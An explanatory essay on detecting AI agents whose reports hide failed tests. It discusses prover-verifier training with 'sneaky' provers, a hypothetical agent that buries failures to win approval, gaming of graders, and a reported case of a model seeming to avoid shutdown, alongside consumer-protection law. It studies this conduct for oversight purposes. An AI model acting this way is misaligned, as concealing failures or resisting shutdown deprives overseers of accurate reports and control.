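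The researchers then turned the training into a game between a small model, the verifier, and a larger model, the prover. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. In each new round, the researchers retrained the verifier with solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

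Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. This is fairly strong evidence because it comes from 75 people and almost 16,000 judgments. However, it covers only one kind of problem, and the method works only when the right answers are known.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score, whether or not the prover's answers were correct. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. The verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. The human test was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

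The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and the solutions poor, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems, but a developer should probably try verifiers of several sizes.

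Training with the game also left the prover less accurate than training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. They suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution clearly. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with older, smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of maths problems right, and 56.9% were right after a second model rewrote its solutions. A model trained with a version of the original game got 22.3% right. This model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap.

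Kim and Lee counted a rewrite as faithful if it gave the same final answer as the original. That standard is too weak for a test report, because a rewrite could correctly list three failed tests but omit why they failed. Kim and Lee observed that the text became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test the rewrites on people.

Developers can't rely on ordinary reward models to encourage legibility. Roytburg and colleagues found that reward models' scores were only weakly related to how much a model's reasoning helped weaker models finish problems. Reasoning from more capable models didn't help more either. Of the twelve models they tested, GPT-OSS-120B got the most answers right but ranked eleventh at helping weaker models.

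### Keeping the tests useful

A developer who trains on reading time should reward a report for clarity only if it passes the earlier content checks, including the one on how certain each claim sounds.

After training, the developer should give the old and new agents the same tasks and have new readers compare their reports, because people who helped with the training may be used to the agent's style. The readers should see old and new reports in random order, which avoids the problem in Kirchner and colleagues' pilot. In their main study, the researchers also limited each person to four hours and didn't say which judgments were right.

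A developer who tests reports on a small group of readers can easily miss a change. Suppose 80% of readers find all three failures in the old agent's reports and 70% do in the new agent's. With 150 readers for each agent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is just under 10 percentage points, so the developer could barely detect the drop.

The readers should include everyone who depends on the reports, such as developers and auditors, and any programs that process them. The developer should also ask the readers about facts that weren't part of the training, because an agent may learn to put failed tests at the top and let everything else become harder to find.

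Lamparth and colleagues also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and trying the correction on at least two different starting models. For reports, it also makes sense to track jargon, layout and the number of qualifications. If quality falls, the developer can try a weaker penalty. If the resulting agent is better than the original, the first penalty was too strong. If no weaker penalty helps, the penalized feature was probably useful.

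The developer can sometimes find these problems without a full training run, by generating 64 reports for each task and having people read the one that the reward scores highest. This only roughly predicts what training would do, but it may show early on that clipped or unreadable reports score higher.

Finally, the developer should keep some measures out of training altogether. These could include the intent-based test, timings from a separate group of readers, and questions about other facts. A developer who trains 20 agents and picks the one with the best held-out score is optimising that score even if it was never part of the reward, so the chosen agent needs another test with new readers and questions.

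## Choosing a test by what the verdict is for

Once a report fails the outcome-only test, somebody has to decide how to respond, for example by rewriting the report, changing the training reward, delaying a release or blaming the company that made the agent. They need to know the sender's purpose only if it would change their response.

### Rewriting a report

The agent's purpose makes no difference when deciding whether to rewrite a report. Agents A and B sent the same bare log, and adding the same opening line fixes both. The developer only has to compare the time the rewrite takes with the time it saves readers. With a threshold of 5 minutes, every flagged report wastes more than 5 minutes of each reader's time, so a 3-minute rewrite saves time overall with one reader, and a 20-minute rewrite does so with four.

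Who rewrites the log can matter. If the developer asks agent B to make its own log clearer, the agent may add a summary that lists forty harmless warnings above the three failures. To guard against this, the developer can give the job to a different writer or time readers again on the new version.

### Changing a training reward

To correct a reward, the developer needs to know why it favoured the hard-to-read presentation. They can find out by comparing the scores graders give with and without a list of the failures, but not by examining the agent's present intentions.

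The developer should keep the intent-based verdict out of the reward, since training against it may remove only the signs of intent. They can still use the verdict to choose a repair. A penalty on bare logs may be enough for an agent that sends them out of habit, but agent B would look for another hard-to-read format that the penalty doesn't cover. The developer should therefore also remove what agent B gains when a reader misses a failure, for example by counting the task as complete when the agent sends its report rather than when someone approves the change.

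### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Knowing an agent's purpose is most useful for predicting what it will do next. Suppose the developer requires every report to open with the names of the failed tests. That solves the problem with agent A. Agent B still gains if the developer approves the change, so it might name the tests and then explain the failures in jargon that makes them sound routine.

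Suppose that under the new rule, senders with a habit still hinder the reader in 5% of runs with failures, and purposeful senders do so in 40%. If the developer knows only that the outcome-only test flagged a report, and 19 of 166 such reports come from purposeful senders, the best forecast is:

(19 × 40% + 147 × 5%) / 166 ≈ 9%

The forecast doesn't match the behavior of any sender in the example. It is nearly twice the true rate for most senders and less than a quarter of the true rate for the few that are trying to hide something.

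Knowing an agent's purpose can also make a forecast more favourable. If both agents move to a job where nobody has to approve anything, agent B no longer has a reason to hinder the reader and may well write clearly, while agent A will keep pasting logs.

These forecasts assume that the purpose stays the same from one setting to the next, which is doubtful for language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to have a goal of avoiding shutdown, but the signs of that goal disappeared when researchers clarified its instructions. If the developer can run the outcome-only test in the new setting, with the people who will read the reports there, they should trust that result over a forecast based on motive. Evidence of purpose is worth gathering mainly when they can't run that test, or when a failure in the new setting would be too harmful to risk.

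### Releasing a model

Before a release, the developer should first look at the outcome-only results for reports of failed tests, because an overall average can hide those results. If an agent's reports are hard to read only when tests fail, faulty changes are likely to get through, whatever the agent's reasons.

Intent matters because users will put the agent in settings the developer never tried. An agent that hides failures when it gains by it may pass every test in which it has nothing to gain. Evidence that the agent hid information on purpose should therefore make the developer rely less on good test results. The evidence needn't be strong, because the developer can delay a release for another week of testing and go ahead if nothing turns up.

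### How sure to be

A simple rule shows how much evidence each decision needs. Let p be the chance that a flagged report is purposeful. Let b be the benefit of treating it as purposeful when it is, and h the harm of doing so when it isn't, both compared with simply fixing the report. Treating it as purposeful pays if

p × b > (1 − p) × h

which is the same as

b/h > (1 − p)/p

If 19 of 166 flags are purposeful, leaving 147 that are not, the benefit of a correct finding must be more than 147/19, or about 7.7, times the harm of a wrong one.

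Better evidence lowers this figure. Suppose the evaluator reruns each flagged case many times, with and without an incentive to hide the failures. If this second test detects 80% of the purposeful reports and misclassifies 10% of the innocent ones as purposeful, it will identify about 15 purposeful reports correctly and about 15 innocent ones wrongly.

| Evidence | Purposeful reports | b/h must exceed |
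| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome-only flag | 19 of 166 | 7.7 |
| Flag, and the layout changes when tests fail | 15 of 62 | 3.1 |
| Flag, and the reruns indicate purpose | about 15 of 30 | 1.0 |

Suppose delaying a release for a week does 10 units of good if the agent is hiding failures and 1 unit of harm if it isn't. The ratio of good to harm is 10, and the flag alone justifies the delay. If telling customers that the agent deceived them does 10 units of good when true and 5 units of harm when false, the ratio is only 2, so the evaluator should wait for the reruns before telling them.

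People will disagree about b and h, and the company that made the agent will probably put h much higher than its customers do. Under the rule, they at least have to argue about those two numbers.

The evaluator may also not know how common purposeful reports are. They can instead calculate how common these reports would have to be to justify an accusation. With a ratio of 2, an accusation is justified only if at least a third of flagged reports are purposeful. If the outcome-only test flags 95% of purposeful reports and 15% of the others, as in the example, about 7% of all reports would have to be purposeful, but only 2% are. An evaluator who can't defend an estimate as high as 7% shouldn't accuse anyone based on a flag alone.

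### Blaming or fining a company

To blame a company for hiding something, an investigator has to establish the company's purpose, which may differ from the system's. Agent B may hide failures although nobody at the company wanted it to. Or a company may order a layout that makes its fees hard to find, and an agent with no aim of its own may follow the template. That agent would pass the intent-based test even though somebody meant to hinder the reader. Evidence against the company is more likely to come from its instructions, its emails and its choice of training reward than from an experiment on the agent.

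Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wants to look only at the people behind an AI agent. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that in September 2026 he rejected descriptions of AI agents as having "wills and desires of their own" and suggested that the developers who instruct them would be liable for harm. This approach works well for the buried fees, but its implications are less clear for agent B, whose developers never told it to hide anything.

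A fine meant only to make companies pay for the burdens they impose can be based on the outcome and some evidence that the company could have prevented it. If the penalty also condemns the company as dishonest, it requires evidence that the company meant to hide the information.

### Effect and purpose in law

Existing rules on unclear information differ in how much they depend on purpose. Suppose an online lender's chatbot describes a loan truthfully but mentions the late-payment fee only in its ninth paragraph, in jargon. (The rules below mostly protect consumers, so they wouldn't normally cover a developer reading a test log at work.)

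The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive comes closest to the outcome-only test. Under Article 7(2), a trader commits a misleading omission by hiding material information, or by providing it in an unclear, unintelligible, ambiguous or untimely manner, if this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A trader can break this rule without meaning to confuse anyone. Article 7 also takes account of the limits of the medium, much as the outcome-only test limits the sender's budget. The lender would have trouble using those limits as a defence, since a chatbot can easily put a fee in its first paragraph.

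US law on deception also starts from the effect. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and concerns something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. It also specifies the receiver, judging a message aimed at a particular group by that group's knowledge. For example, it would expect doctors to understand an advertisement that might confuse their patients.

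An evaluator of AI reports could use several of the FTC's examples. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. In one case, the FTC found fine print inadequate partly because very few readers would bother to read it. In another, it accepted fine print for a qualification "of only limited relevance". The prominence a fact needs therefore depends on how much it matters to the reader.

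The seller's intent can help prove two of the FTC's three conditions, though it isn't one of them. If a seller intended to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that it was reasonable for a consumer to take that meaning. If the seller intended to imply a claim, the FTC infers that the claim mattered to buyers. So if the lender's emails showed that it wanted customers to think there was no late fee, the FTC would need less evidence about how customers read the chatbot's answer.

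The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar approach in interpreting a law that bans materially interfering with a consumer's ability to understand a financial product. Under its *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2023), an investigator can establish interference by showing that the company intended it, that it was the natural consequence of what the company did, or that consumers in fact failed to understand. The statement covers disclosures buried in fine print, complex language or jargon. For the most important terms, including prices and the consequences of default, it may be reasonable to presume interference if the company doesn't convey them prominently or clearly. The lender's late fee would probably count as one of these terms.

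Both agencies thus use purpose as evidence of effect. This makes sense for companies, since a lender that sets out to confuse its customers probably knows what confuses them, and investigators can read its emails. AI evaluators can measure the effect directly by timing readers, but an AI's purpose is hard to establish, so they would gain little by using it as evidence of effect.

The CFPB's statement also covers a case that the outcome-only test misses. Offering a product too complicated for the company to explain adequately may itself interfere with understanding. An honest explanation of that product passes the outcome-only test because no clearer version of the same content exists. An agent could exploit this by writing a program so tangled that no accurate report on it could be short. To catch that, the evaluator would have to ask whether a simpler program would have done the job, in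 addition to checking whether the report could have been simpler.

The CFPB withdrew the statement in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal isn't necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) says that the CFPB's notice doesn't question the analysis in any of the documents. The ban itself comes from Congress and still applies. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) lists a possible rule to clarify the ban, with preliminary work planned for November 2026.

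The EU AI Act refers to both purpose and effect in one sentence. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a), which bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* concludes from the word "effect" that the ban doesn't require intention. That is clearly right about the distortion, and according to the Act's preamble, the company supplying or using the system needn't have intended significant harm either. But "purposefully" describes the technique, so the ban may still require a purposeful technique even when the distortion is unintended.

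The sentence also leaves open whose purpose counts. It forbids companies to supply or use such a system, but the system is what "deploys" the technique. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman examined a draft with almost the same wording in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) and applied "purposefully" to the system. They wanted to judge the system's intent by its behaviour, much as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. On that reading, agent B's technique would be purposeful even if its developers didn't know about it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the article but don't bind the courts. Paul, Weiss nevertheless expects judges to find them persuasive (*European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025).

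The ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, which a single late fee would rarely cause. It is less clear whether the ban covers small harms that build up. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent the damage a chatbot can do over a long series of seemingly insignificant conversations.

The FTC's newest proposal, its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), depends more on the company's purpose. It would apply the law on deception to AI outputs, and the FTC took comments on it until 31 July. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could be deceiving its users if it intentionally designs a system to pursue undisclosed objectives that they wouldn't reasonably expect. Errors that come from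 the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concern. A company can protect itself by disclosing the objective, but not in fine print.

Agent B falls between these two categories, because its bare log isn't an error and its developers didn't design it to hide failures. The lender's chatbot is easier to classify if the lender told it to play down the fee, because the lender chose an objective that customers wouldn't expect.

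US agencies have recently moved from judging discrimination by its effects towards judging it by its purpose. In April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its rule on credit discrimination and narrowed a related ban to statements that show an intent to discriminate, according to its *Regulations and policy* page. In August, the FTC announced that it would stop pursuing claims based on unequal effects alone, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026), while 14 state attorneys general reaffirmed their support for such claims. These changes don't affect the rules on unclear disclosures, but they show that regulators who agree about the effects of a practice can still disagree about whether effects should be enough for liability.

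### Screening first, then looking for purpose

An evaluator who faces several of these decisions at once can run the tests in two stages. The evaluator first applies the outcome-only test to every report, and the developer fixes any problems it flags. The evaluator then checks only the flagged reports for evidence that the agent hid information on purpose. If there is none, the developer changes the template or the reward. If there is strong evidence, the developer also checks the agent's earlier reports, removes whatever the agent gains when failures are missed, and has someone else verify its work for a while.

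Screening first greatly reduces the testing needed. Rerunning a report 20 times with the incentive and 20 times without it takes 40 runs. Testing all 1,000 reports in the example would take 40,000 runs, but testing only the 166 flagged ones takes 6,640.

However, the screen misses one of the 20 purposeful reports. It also misses failed attempts, such as when an agent chose a log to hide failures from a developer who, it turned out, had a search tool. Such an attempt is a good predictor of how the agent will treat a reader without the tool. The evaluator can look for both by also rerunning a random sample of the reports that passed. A sample of 100 adds 4,000 runs, which still keeps the total to about a quarter of 40,000.

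One objection is that senders who unintentionally make information hard to find avoid the stronger response, even when they do more damage. Suppose agent A sends 200 bare logs containing failures in a month, and each wastes 22 minutes of the developer's time, for a total of about 73 hours. Agent B deliberately hides failures in only five reports, which waste less than 2 hours, but agent B receives the stronger response.

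This is reasonable for some parts of the response. Searching earlier reports for other tricks makes sense for agent B, which may have found other ways to hinder readers, but it would waste time for agent A, which isn't trying to hide anything. However, the 73 hours lost to agent A's reports are a good reason to fix them first and, if anyone has to pay for the lost time, to charge agent A's developer. Urgency and compensation should depend on the damage, whatever the second stage finds.

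The two stages could also reward a company for not investigating. If the stronger response requires evidence of purpose, a company that suspects its agent may prefer not to do the reruns or keep the training records. A regulator or a large customer can reduce this temptation with a deadline. If the agent's reports still fail the outcome-only test three months after the first flag, the company faces the stronger response without further evidence of purpose. By then the company is close to reckless, because it has known about the burden on readers since the first flag and could have removed it.

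A deadline also helps when training selected the habit because it hindered graders. An agent trained this way may pass the second stage, since it isn't currently trying to hide anything. But its developer chose the graders and can replace them or give them the list of failures before training the next version.
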